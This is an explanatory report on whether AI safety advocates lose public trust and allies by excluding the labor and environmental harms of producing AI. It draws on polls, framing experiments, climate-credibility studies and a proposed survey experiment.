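# Does AI safety lose trust and allies by dismissing the labor and environmental harms of producing AI?

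## What production harms are, and why leaving them out might backfire

AI safety is a research and advocacy community concerned chiefly with catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence. Its members study how a system more capable than people might escape human control or help someone build a weapon, and they press governments to regulate the companies that train the most powerful systems. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, identifies the field's central question as what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control. He is a mathematician who has taught AI ethics but considers most of his own contributions to be in AI safety.

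AI ethics is a research and advocacy community concerned chiefly with present injustice, accountability and the social harms of AI. Its members work on biased decisions, deepfakes, privacy and intellectual property. Häggström also lists the energy that AI systems consume and the carbon they emit among the community's concerns. He says AI ethics and AI safety differ mostly in emphasis. People in both fields want AI to turn out well for society, and plenty of research doesn't fall clearly into either one.

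Some AI safety advocates don't treat the labor and environmental harms of producing AI as part of their cause. A strategic objection is that this loses them public trust and the support of AI ethics researchers, unions and environmental campaigners, and so weakens the policies they want most. Whether that is true depends on several separate facts about how people react.

### Production harms and behavior harms

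Production harms come from making and running AI systems. Machine learning depends on people, usually called data workers, who label data, rate model outputs or moderate content, often through contractors. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes workers who do small tasks on online platforms, from company premises or from home, for poor and insecure pay. An Egyptian worker who labels images on those terms suffers a production harm, and would suffer it even if the finished system never made a mistake. The electricity and water that AI data centers use, and the pollution they cause, are also production harms.

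Behavior harms come from what an AI system does or what people use it to do. For example, a hiring program that marks down applications from women harms them regardless of what the data workers earned or how clean the electricity was. Loss of human control over an advanced system is also a behavior harm, though an extreme one.

Labor and environmental harms can be either production harms or behavior harms. When a company replaces its copywriters with a chatbot, the copywriters suffer a behavior harm, although it concerns work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) covers both the power consumption of data centers, a production harm, and the use of AI to find oil, a behavior harm, in the same section on the environment. AI ethics researchers work on both kinds of harm, while AI safety researchers concentrate on a small and very serious subset of behavior harms. In this report,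 an AI safety agenda has a narrow scope if it leaves out production harms and a wide scope if it also makes demands about them.

### The case for a narrow scope

Advocates who keep to a narrow scope usually reason by cause prioritization, the practice of choosing problems by their scale, by how tractable they are and by how neglected they are. The three factors multiply, which is easiest to see if one writes out what an extra dollar achieves:

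good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving one more percent of the problem) × (percent of the problem solved when resources rise by one percent) × (percent by which one dollar raises the resources)

The three factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness. An extra $1 million adds 1 percent to the budget of a field that spends $100 million, but only 0.001 percent to the budget of a field that spends $100 billion. The larger field would have to do a thousand times better on scale and tractability together to be the better place for the money.

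The argument about scale starts from the worst outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. With eight billion people alive, that is 240 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. For someone who accepts even a tenth of that figure, few problems are comparable in scale, and poor pay for data workers is a much smaller one, however unjust it is.

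The same study makes the argument harder to apply to the environment. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing each other's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, each rating severity only for risks within their expertise. If companies and governments add no new precautions, the panel put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5 percent from dangerous AI capabilities and 21 percent from weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective precautions, it put the probability at 12 percent for both of these risks and for environmental harm.

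That tie is less damaging than it looks, because the study counted as catastrophic anything above a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of loss, along with comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. This puts a very expensive but recoverable environmental loss in the same category as the end of civilization. An advocate worried about extinction can accept every number in the study and still rank extinction above environmental harm. But the advocate can no longer say with much confidence that people who study AI risk consider environmental harm a small matter.

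The precautions in the study also bear on tractability. A drop from about 21 percent to 12 suggests that the experts think a moderate effort against the gravest behavior harms would achieve a good deal. Saeri and colleagues caution that the experts may find these risks tractable or may have assumed that work on them is already under way, or that the high figures may simply have had more room to fall. The study's design cannot tell these explanations apart, so the drop only weakly supports the narrow scope.

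Neglectedness is a stronger reason for AI safety organizations to focus elsewhere. Trade unions, labor inspectors, environmental regulators and climate campaigners have dealt with wages, emissions and water rights for decades. They have members, legal powers and lawyers who know the statutes, all of which a small institute that tests language models lacks. But hardly anyone outside AI safety studies how to tell whether a model is deceiving its evaluators. Saeri and colleagues count capability as one part of responsibility for a risk, along with obligation and causal influence. They note that an actor may be well able to reduce environmental harm but poorly able to deal with AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Most AI safety organizations have the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

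The argument from neglectedness has a weakness because how neglected a problem looks depends on how broadly it is defined. Many groups work on labor rights as a whole, but few may work on the pay and contracts of people who label data for AI companies. An advocate who counts every union in the world as working on that problem has probably defined it too broadly. Neglectedness is therefore a strong reason not to become a labor organization, but a weaker reason to refuse one specific demand about data work.

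Staff and attention are limited as well. While a group of ten people prepares a briefing on data center water permits, it isn't preparing one on model testing, and a legislator with half an hour will remember two requests better than seven. These limits give rise to the fear of dilution, the loss of catastrophic-risk content from an agenda or a law as other demands are added. Häggström warns against assuming that attention is a fixed pool, since interest in one part of a field may draw people to the whole of it. He was discussing whether talk of AI safety starves AI ethics, but his point also applies to whether talk of AI ethics starves AI safety. Still, even if attention grows, a group's working hours won't grow much in the time a campaign has.

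People making the strongest case for a narrow scope can therefore accept everything that critics say about production harms, including the harms to data workers and to people who live near data centers. They claim only that an AI safety researcher's next hour does more good elsewhere, and that other people are better placed to help.

### Not working on a harm, ranking it lower, and dismissing it

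Critics often treat three different things as one. An organization may not work on production harms, just as a heart charity does not work on malaria. It may have compared them with other problems and judged them less important, whether or not it has published that view. Or its people may say openly that production harms are minor, exaggerated or a distraction, which is called public dismissal here.

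Each can occur without the next. The heart charity doesn't need to take a position on malaria. Ranking without dismissal is also common, and Häggström quotes an example from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning. Hinton said that the replacement of humans by smarter machines was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently." Bias is a behavior harm, but someone could rank concerns about wages or water lower in the same way without dismissing them.

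The difference between dismissing a harm and not working on it matters to the objection for two reasons. First, dismissal is more visible. Few people study an organization's program for what is missing, but a remark to a reporter that the water use of data centers is a distraction can spread widely. Even if the remark is accurate for the case in question, listeners may take it as a statement about whose troubles count. Second, an organization can stop dismissing a harm at almost no cost, while working on it takes staff and money. Showing that public dismissal is foolish therefore does not show that anyone should widen their agenda, though critics sometimes infer the second from the first.

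### How the International AI Safety Report changed its scope

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest documented case of production harms dropping out of an AI safety agenda. Governments commissioned this review of the science after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and roughly a hundred experts contribute.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) already had a paragraph on "ghost work", the mostly hidden labor of labeling data and moderating content, and linked it to harm to marginalized workers and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. In the first full edition, of January 2025, Bengio added the opportunities that such work offers and the mental trauma that graphic material can cause. The discussion was still one paragraph, in a section on the unequal global distribution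 of AI research. The environment had its own section, whose summary described AI as a "moderate but rapidly growing contributor" to environmental impacts through its energy use and emissions.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited it to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped the section on the environment and the section that had contained the paragraph on ghost work. In a footnote, they note that the scope is narrower than the year before, when the report also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Data labor is not on that list, perhaps because it never had its own section.

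Bengio and colleagues still discuss labor and energy, but as inputs to AI development, whereas the earlier edition also treated them as sources of harm. Their account of how companies build AI includes data workers among the people who collect and clean training data, and describes the labor-intensive stages of development as sensitive to wage costs and to rules on cross-border contracts. The chapter on future capabilities says that an energy shortage might slow progress. They also kept a section on labor markets, but it covers jobs that AI may take over, which is a behavior harm.

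They gave two reasons for the change. First, careful analysis is most useful to policymakers at the frontier, where uncertainty is greatest. Second, a narrower report would complement assessments of the broader concerns, including the work of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the decision followed extensive consultation. These are the arguments from expertise and from limited attention, restated for a scientific review, and neither implies that environmental harm is small or that evidence had emerged against the earlier section.

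In the last section's terms, this is an openly declared decision not to work on something, rather than a dismissal. A reader who compares only the two tables of contents could easily mistake it for a dismissal. Others have decided differently. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) counts environmental risks among its concerns, including the water that data centers would need in countries already short of it. In a foreword to the 2026 report itself, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied AI safety to inclusion for India and the Global South. There is no settled definition of "safety" that determines whether it includes production harms.

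A government-sponsored report that recommends no policies is limited evidence about the AI safety movement. Still, ministers and officials learn from it what "AI safety" covers.

### The objection in five steps

The claim that a narrow scope backfires is a causal claim, and it holds only if each of the following does:

1. Audiences notice that AI safety advocates leave production harms out.
2. They read the exclusion as disregard for the people and places that bear those harms.
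3. Their trust in the advocates, or their willingness to cooperate with them, falls.
4. The people lost in this way would have mattered to policy.
5. A wider scope would not lose as much elsewhere.

The first step fails if most people have never heard of AI safety or don't know what is on its agenda. The second fails if they see the omission as a division of labor. The third fails if they would have distrusted AI safety anyway. For example, a campaigner who distrusts it because of its ties to technology companies may cite its silence on data work as a reason, even though a dozen statements on data work wouldn't change their mind. The fourth fails if the people who turn away have no influence over the laws in question, would have opposed them anyway, or keep voting for them despite disliking the people who proposed them. The fifth compares the support lost by leaving these harms out with what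 would be lost by taking them up. Demands on wages or data centers might drive off legislators, funders or company staff who would otherwise have supported rules on dangerous models, and they take up working hours in any case.

The argument fails if any of its five steps fails, and small doubts about each step add up quickly. If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 percent. At 90 percent per step, it would be about 59 percent. Treating each step as simply true or false is a bit too strict, since the loss of trust and the importance of a lost ally are matters of degree. But the calculation shows why a single striking poll or quarrel isn't enough to establish the conclusion.

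The chain may also hold for only some audiences. A union that represents data workers will notice things that the general public does not, and its help may be worth more in some parliaments than in others. The chain may also hold for only one form of exclusion. Public dismissal by itself establishes the first step and most of the second, and the fifth is hardly in doubt because an organization loses so little by stopping. If an organization merely works on other things, the argument has to show all three steps.

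The five steps include no claim that production harms are as bad as catastrophic ones. The objection is that even if advocates are right to put catastrophic harms first, excluding production harms might not serve their own goals. Suppose an hour spent on model testing does ten times as much good as an hour spent on data workers' contracts. If the hour on contracts wins the support of a union federation, and a law on model testing gets through parliament only because of that support, then the hour on contracts did more good even by the advocates' own measure. Anyone who applies cause prioritization consistently has to count such effects, because the tractability of a problem depends partly on who is willing to help with it.

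Conversely, critics may be entirely right about how much data workers suffer, but the strategic objection may still fail because nobody whose support matters has noticed.

### Legitimacy, trust and popularity

The third step involves trust, which people arguing about it tend to confuse with legitimacy and popularity. Legitimacy is an audience's belief that a group is entitled to speak for the public interest. Trust is an audience's readiness to rely on what a group says or promises when the audience cannot check for itself. Popularity is how much people like a group or favor what it asks for.

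Popularity, legitimacy and credibility often go together, but they need not. Most people accept a tax office's right to collect taxes and trust its arithmetic, but few like it. A local campaign against a data center may be popular in its county and have a strong claim to speak for the residents, even though engineers don't trust its figures on water. People may believe AI safety researchers about what a model can do and still question their right to decide which dangers the public should worry about. Agreement is separate from all three, because someone can think a warning is correct and still resent the person who gives it.

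Neglecting production harms seems most likely to affect the legitimacy of AI safety advocates. Someone who claims to speak for humanity but says nothing about the people who labeled the data invites the question of which humans they mean. Whether audiences actually ask that question belongs to the second step. Surveys can miss a loss of legitimacy because a poll on safety testing measures how popular the policy is. Support can stay high while a union or an environmental group concludes that the people behind the policy do not speak for its members. Distrust also doesn't always prevent cooperation, since organizations regularly work with partners they don't trust when both want the same law.

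### An early case for a coalition

In the spring of 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, Gideon Futerman wrote an essay making an early case for a political alliance between AI safety and AI ethics. He had come to the subject from the politics of solar geoengineering. Others had already tried to bring the two fields together, mostly through research.

Futerman traces the harm to a small number of companies that decide which systems to build and release, while everyone else bears the risk without having agreed to it. AI ethics researchers tend to think that these systems are "stochastic parrots", programs that imitate language without understanding it, while AI safety researchers tend to think that they may soon surpass human intelligence. Futerman argues that it makes little political difference who is right, because a superintelligent system is dangerous, so is a stupid one with too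 much power over hospitals or weapons, and the same firms are responsible in both cases. The remedies are also the same. They are to slow or stop the research, reduce the hype, and bring in public scrutiny through competition law, liability for harmful outputs, limits on computing power and lawsuits.

He argues that each side would gain something from a coalition. AI ethics researchers had understood the problem of corporate power earlier and had done more to deflate the hype, while AI safety researchers brought urgency and the idea of governing research before anyone deploys a product. His main precedent is his own field, where he says the technology was held up for a decade by coalitions with fewer members and less money than this one could have. He also thought the months after ChatGPT's release were a rare opportunity, which the two communities might waste by fighting each other.

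Readers mainly objected that the size of the harm matters. One argued that if superintelligence is nowhere near, the expected harm is far smaller, and it no longer follows that anyone should oppose the companies at all. Wind farms do some damage to wildlife, but that does not make them bad on balance. On this view, a specific danger, such as AI in command of nuclear weapons, would call for a specific rule rather than a general campaign. Futerman answered that he was writing for people who already think the present course is too dangerous, for whatever reason, and that the difference in magnitude does not affect what they should do next. His answer is consistent, but it narrows the argument considerably, because it gives legislators or union officials who are not already alarmed little reason to join those who are.

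Another reader worried that people in a large coalition may become less honest by no longer saying things their partners find strange, which would be especially harmful to a community that depends on clear reasoning. Futerman accepted this drawback but replied that partners also know things the community doesn't, so it is unclear whether a coalition would understand more or less overall.

His argument mostly concerns behavior harms. Of the two main kinds of production harm, it fits data centers quite well and data work less well. If companies trained fewer and smaller models, they would need less power and water, so a slowdown would serve both people who fear catastrophe and people who live near data centers. Data workers, however, are often employed by a contractor or an online platform, and paying them better would not by itself slow the development of dangerous systems. A slowdown would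 not raise their pay either, and might well leave them with less work. An alliance with data workers would therefore require groups that want different things to support each other, but in the essay he argues from shared goals and does not explain how such an exchange would work.

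## Effects on public trust

The first three steps of the objection, from noticing the omission to losing trust, are unlikely to hold for the general public unless people already care about the harms of producing AI. Many Americans care about the environmental harms, and more do now than a year ago.

### What people worry about

In September 2025 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 3,154 American adults how concerned they were about the environmental impacts of four industries. AP-NORC (2025) reports that 41 percent were very or extremely concerned about AI, compared with 29 percent for both cryptocurrencies and meat production and 23 percent for air travel. The Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, which funds the poll, reports in *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026) that the figure for AI rose to 53 percent in the next wave, and from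 38 to 60 percent among young Americans. Concern about the other three industries did not rise significantly.

Gallup (2026) found similar results when it telephoned 1,000 adults in March 2026 and asked how much they personally worried about each of several environmental problems. For "the environmental impact of artificial intelligence, or AI, data centers", 46 percent said a great deal and 24 percent a fair amount. The Miami Herald reported that this ranked fourth among eight problems, behind three that concern water and just ahead of global warming at 44 percent. The gap between AI data centers and global warming is within the poll's four-point margin of error.

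These polls compare AI with other environmental problems. A safety campaign also needs to know how environmental worries compare with people's other fears about AI, and they rank lower there. Ipsos (2025) interviewed 4,446 adults for Reuters in August 2025. GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity* reports that 77 percent worried about political chaos caused by rivals of the United States, 71 percent about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, 66 percent about AI replacing relationships between people, and 61 percent about its electricity use. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) adds that 67 percent expected unpredictable consequences that people could not control. The share for electricity use was the lowest of the five but still a clear majority, and some of those people may have been thinking of their bills rather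 than pollution.

AP-NORC also found that 44 percent of respondents expected AI to do more to hurt than to help society as a whole over the next ten years. The figure was 36 percent for the economy and 33 percent for the environment, and another 24 percent were unsure about the environment.

Survey figures on fear of extinction depend heavily on the wording of the question. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025. Participants marked which of 20 possible harms worried them. Job loss came first at 64 percent, followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves at 56 percent and misinformation at 52 percent. A rogue AI that destroys civilization came last at 27 percent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. That is 40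 points below the share who told Ipsos that AI would have consequences beyond human control. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three months. The wording probably explains the gap, since "unpredictable consequences" would describe almost any new technology, while the end of civilization is about as extreme as a harm can be. Advocates can therefore find a figure to support the claim that people fear catastrophe more than electricity use, or the opposite claim.

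Concern about AI data centers also differs by party. In Gallup's poll, 56 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of independents worried a great deal about them, compared with 27 percent of Republicans. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI than other threats* reports a narrower party gap in the 2025 AP-NORC poll, 13 points, the smallest for any of the four industries. The two polls' questions differ too much to show that the gap has grown. But advocates who need votes from both parties can't assume that silence on data centers bothers everyone equally.

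There is much less evidence of public concern for data workers. The figures on work in these polls are about jobs that AI may take, which is a harm from AI's behavior rather than from its production. The 71 percent figure from Ipsos therefore doesn't show that the public cares about the people who label data.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, a survey by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), gives an indirect clue. It presented 960 Americans with scenarios about an invented chatbot, illustrating 12 ways such systems fail. Participants readily recognized failures that appear in the output, such as made-up facts, but often missed those that arise earlier, such as in how developers collect and use data. The survey didn't ask about wages, and it left out the resources AI consumes because people don't usually see these when they use a chatbot. They don't usually see data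 workers either. People can at least read about a data center in the local paper or see a charge on their electricity bill, but the workers who label training data are usually far away and employed by contractors the public has never heard of.

### Whether people notice what is missing

Someone can worry about AI's water use without knowing what an AI safety institute works on. The polls show that some people might object to the omission, but not that they know about it.

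There are reasons to doubt that AI safety loses public trust by dismissing the labor and environmental harms of producing AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, and the Bletchley Park summit barely affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Search volume is a crude measure, as the paper acknowledges, and these figures are a year old. In the paper's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Most of them probably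 don't notice that AI safety leaves out labor and environmental harms until a critic, a journalist or a dismissive remark from its advocates draws attention to the omission.

People's reactions to an AI safety researcher who dismisses these harms may depend on whether they see the researcher as independent or as part of the industry. Anthropic asked people whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Fifteen percent trusted AI companies, 20 percent the federal government and 43 percent independent experts. People could place AI safety researchers in either the most or the least trusted of these groups, since some work at independent institutes and others at AI companies. An independent researcher who plays down a data center's water use sounds rather like the company that wants to build it. If listeners then associate the researcher with the company, the researcher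 loses the advantage of being independent. This is a guess about how people would react, and Anthropic's question doesn't test it.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Critics of AI safety often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses beforehand. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

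Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about its immediate harms to society, and another about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up an outcome's probability with its impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings, with p values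 adjusted upward to account for the 69 hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
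| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

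The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In six of the seven comparisons that concern rose slightly, though most of the increases were small enough to be due to chance. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

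The one drop came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but a strict adjustment makes real effects easier to miss, so this is weak evidence that there was no effect. A better reason to discount the drop is that it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. Based on the unadjusted p value of 0.45, the true effect in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A large distraction from immediate harms is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

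Hoes and Gilardi name bias, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job loss as immediate harms, all of which are behavior harms. Their article does not discuss the pay of data workers or pollution from data centers, so applying its result to production harms assumes that people react to those the same way. That seems reasonable for the environment, which people already worry about, but less so for data work, which many may never have thought about.

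Even with that assumption, the result doesn't show that advocates can dismiss present harms without losing trust. Hoes and Gilardi varied which danger people read about, not whether an advocate dismissed another danger. Across the three experiments they measured 19 outcomes, including concern about AI, support for regulation and willingness to sign a petition, but none was trust in a speaker or an organization.

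If anything, the result makes dismissal look riskier. The headlines left people about as concerned about bias and job loss as before, so an advocate who belittles those harms is addressing an audience that still cares about them. The result is more reassuring for advocates who simply keep to their own subject, since their warnings don't seem to reduce concern about other harms.

### Which messages move people to act

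Trippenbach and colleagues had a more practical aim, which was to find out what would work better than warnings of extinction at getting the public to demand rules on AI. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they write as campaigners. They say early warnings of extinction moved them to act, but they think these warnings have failed to build a movement.

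In a survey in five countries, 57 percent of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. In October 2025, the same researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This format forced people to choose, whereas on rating scales they often mark everything as important.

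Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People were more likely to reject the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk scoring lowest. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth. One clumsy message about an AI therapist considerably lowered the mental health average, so a theme's score can depend heavily on three sentences.

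The environment and data work were not among the six themes. Since the method only compares the listed messages with each other, we can't tell from the scores whether a message about water or data workers' pay would have ranked above jobs or below extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues think their results arose because people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives, although they admit they have not tested this explanation for AI. If they are right, a message about a data center at the edge of town would do well, while one about the contract of a data worker on another continent would do poorly.

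Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to begin with jobs and children, then steer public pressure toward rules that would also limit catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm. This would widen the agenda, but only to other behavior harms. An advocate could follow all of this advice without mentioning production harms. So even if talking only about extinction loses public support, it doesn't follow that raising production harms is the way to win it back.

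The environment might matter more to one group in the survey. The researchers used answers to 15 questions to sort respondents into 20 clusters, then looked for the clusters most worried about AI and most willing to act. One of these, called "World Guardians", represents about 31 million people in the five countries. Its members tend to be affluent and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. They worry more than average about climate change, which they expect AI to make worse, and 60 percent of them think there is too little regulation of AI. A safety advocate who calls the environmental harms a distraction would put off people in this group, most of whom already want more regulation.

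The message test measured how compelling people found a sentence, which is closer to popularity than to trust. Participants didn't learn who was speaking. A message about children might persuade people to sign a petition without improving the reputation of the group that wrote it, and they might even resent the group if they thought it was using children to promote a different cause. The campaign organizations that ran the test also have an interest in finding that public campaigns can work. Their low score for extinction is more credible because it runs against the habits of their own community, although they had picked out jobs and relationships before the test.

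### What costs an advocate credibility

The closest evidence on trust itself comes from research on climate communication. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher. He advises the audience to fly less and use less energy at home, and recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. An audience member then asks how much energy he uses himself. In one version, he has a modest home, a low energy bill and green electricity. In the other, he has a large home and a high bill, and hasn't switched to green electricity or bought efficient appliances.

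Participants rated the researcher's credibility on six statements, which Attari and colleagues combined into a scale from −1 to +1. The researcher with the modest home scored 0.51 on average, and the one with the large home scored 0.07. The large home also reduced support for five of the six policies by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, the most popular of the six, the drop was only 0.07 points and could have been due to chance. The same team found a similar loss of credibility in an earlier study, *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice*.

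Credibility fell by 22 percent of its scale, while policy support fell by only 5 percent of its own. Part of the fall in credibility comes from the questions used to measure it, because two of the six statements concern the researcher's behavior rather than his knowledge or honesty. One of them is that his behavior is consistent with his advice, which anyone who had read the story about his large home would have to reject. Still, a moderate loss of trust in the researcher somewhat reduced support for his policies, even though his heating bill has no bearing on whether a carbon tax works.

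Attari and colleagues ran another experiment, with 1,772 people, to test whether a researcher with a high carbon footprint could regain credibility. Some participants learned that the researcher used to fly all over the world or waste energy at home but had since cut back. Even a partial change, such as flying only twice a year, restored his credibility to about that of a researcher with a low footprint.

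Much of this should carry over to AI safety. People judge a message partly by who delivers it, even when what they learn about that person is irrelevant to the message, so an organization could be right about dangerous models and still lose trust over its conduct. The recovery also suggests that a group that has dismissed production harms could repair much of the damage by changing what it says.

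The main difference is hypocrisy. The climate researcher in Attari and colleagues' study ignores his own advice, but a safety group that asks companies to test their models and says nothing about data workers' wages isn't contradicting itself. A closer parallel would be a safety group that told companies to take responsibility for everyone their systems affect while buying cheap labeling for its own experiments. Publicly dismissing labor and environmental harms isn't hypocrisy either. It may look like indifference, which could also reduce trust, but Attari and colleagues did not test that.

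Attari and colleagues' participants read about the energy bill just before answering the questions, but in real life most people would never find out about it. The participants were also young, well educated and much more liberal than the country as a whole, and the experiment did not test whether the effect lasted. Attari and colleagues also cite research showing that legislators respond far more to organized activists than to public opinion. If that holds for AI, a small loss of trust among the general public matters less than losing the support of a union or an environmental group.

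### An experiment on safety groups themselves

None of these studies changes what a safety group says about production harms and then measures trust in that group. An experiment could do so at no great cost. Every participant would read a short news article about an invented AI safety organization that wants a law requiring safety tests for the most powerful models. The article would come in six versions:

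1. The article doesn't mention production harms, and a neutral paragraph about the group's history keeps the length the same.
2. The reporter describes a production harm and notes that the group's program leaves it out.
3. The reporter gives the same description, and the group's spokesperson replies that the harm is real but that other organizations are better placed to deal with it.
4. The spokesperson replies that the harm is real but less serious than losing control of advanced AI.
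5. The spokesperson replies that people exaggerate the harm and that it distracts from the real danger.
6. The spokesperson replies that the group wants the law to deal with the harm as well.

Half of the articles that describe a harm would be about data workers and half about a data center, in case people react differently to the two. Comparing reactions to the article that omits production harms and the one in which the reporter points out the omission would show how people respond when they notice it. The articles with a reply all contain the same description of the harm, so any difference in how people react to them must come from what the spokesperson says.

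The most important outcome would be trust, meaning whether participants would believe the group if it said a certain model was dangerous and they had no way to check. Researchers should also ask participants whether the group is entitled to speak for the public, whether it cares about the people who bear the harm, and whether they support the proposed law. Giving them a chance to sign a petition for the law would show whether their answers affect what they do. An open question about what the group overlooked would show how many readers of the article that omits production harms noticed the omission themselves. It should come last, because asking it earlier would suggest to them that something was missing.

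The sample would need to be fairly large because the effect on support for the law may be small. In the climate experiment, with about 300 people per version, the standard error of a difference in policy support was 0.07 points. Based on that figure, a study would need about 1,150 people per version to have the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points, half of what Attari and colleagues typically found. The total would be roughly 7,000 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Recruiting equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would be worthwhile, since a demand about data centers might raise trust in one party and lower it in the other. A second survey two weeks later could test whether the effects last and whether a group that takes back a dismissive remark recovers as the climate researcher did.

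If trust falls when the spokesperson dismisses the harm but not when he leaves it to others, advocates can keep their narrow scope as long as they don't dismiss the harm when talking to reporters. If pointing out the omission lowers trust and only a demand to deal with the harm restores it, the critics are right about how the public reacts. If people trust the group less but support the law just as much, the law's advocates have lost little that they need from the public.

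## Effects on relations with AI ethics researchers

Most of the public never learns what AI safety leaves out, but AI ethics researchers almost certainly do, because they publish at many of the same conferences and read the same government reports. The objection still needs evidence that they take the omission as disregard, that they stay away because of it, and that safety policy is worse off without them.

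### Why production harms matter to AI ethics researchers

In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned against building ever larger language models. They discussed energy and carbon before biased text. They argued it was unfair that people in the Maldives, which rising seas may flood, would bear some of the environmental harm of large English-language models while nobody was building comparable models in their own language. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper, which made it a landmark in AI ethics researchers' quarrel with AI companies.

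An advocate who practices cause prioritization would ask how much warming one model causes and conclude that it is very little. Bender and Gebru asked who is harmed, who benefits and who made the decision. By that reasoning, even a small harm can be important evidence of how a company treats people who can't fight back, and a data worker's contract is evidence of the same kind. If a company cheats its cleaners out of ten dollars a week, the sum is trivial next to its profits, but customers might reasonably expect the company to treat such people the same way when it designs its products.

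In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks, published an open letter asking companies to pause training the most powerful AI systems. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper *Stochastic Parrots*, replied within days. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored what companies were already doing, starting with the exploitation of workers and the mass taking of data. They also wanted a say for workers traumatized by filtering chatbot output. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking AI-generated content, but objected to its choice of which harms to treat as the problem, so the dispute was partly about legitimacy.

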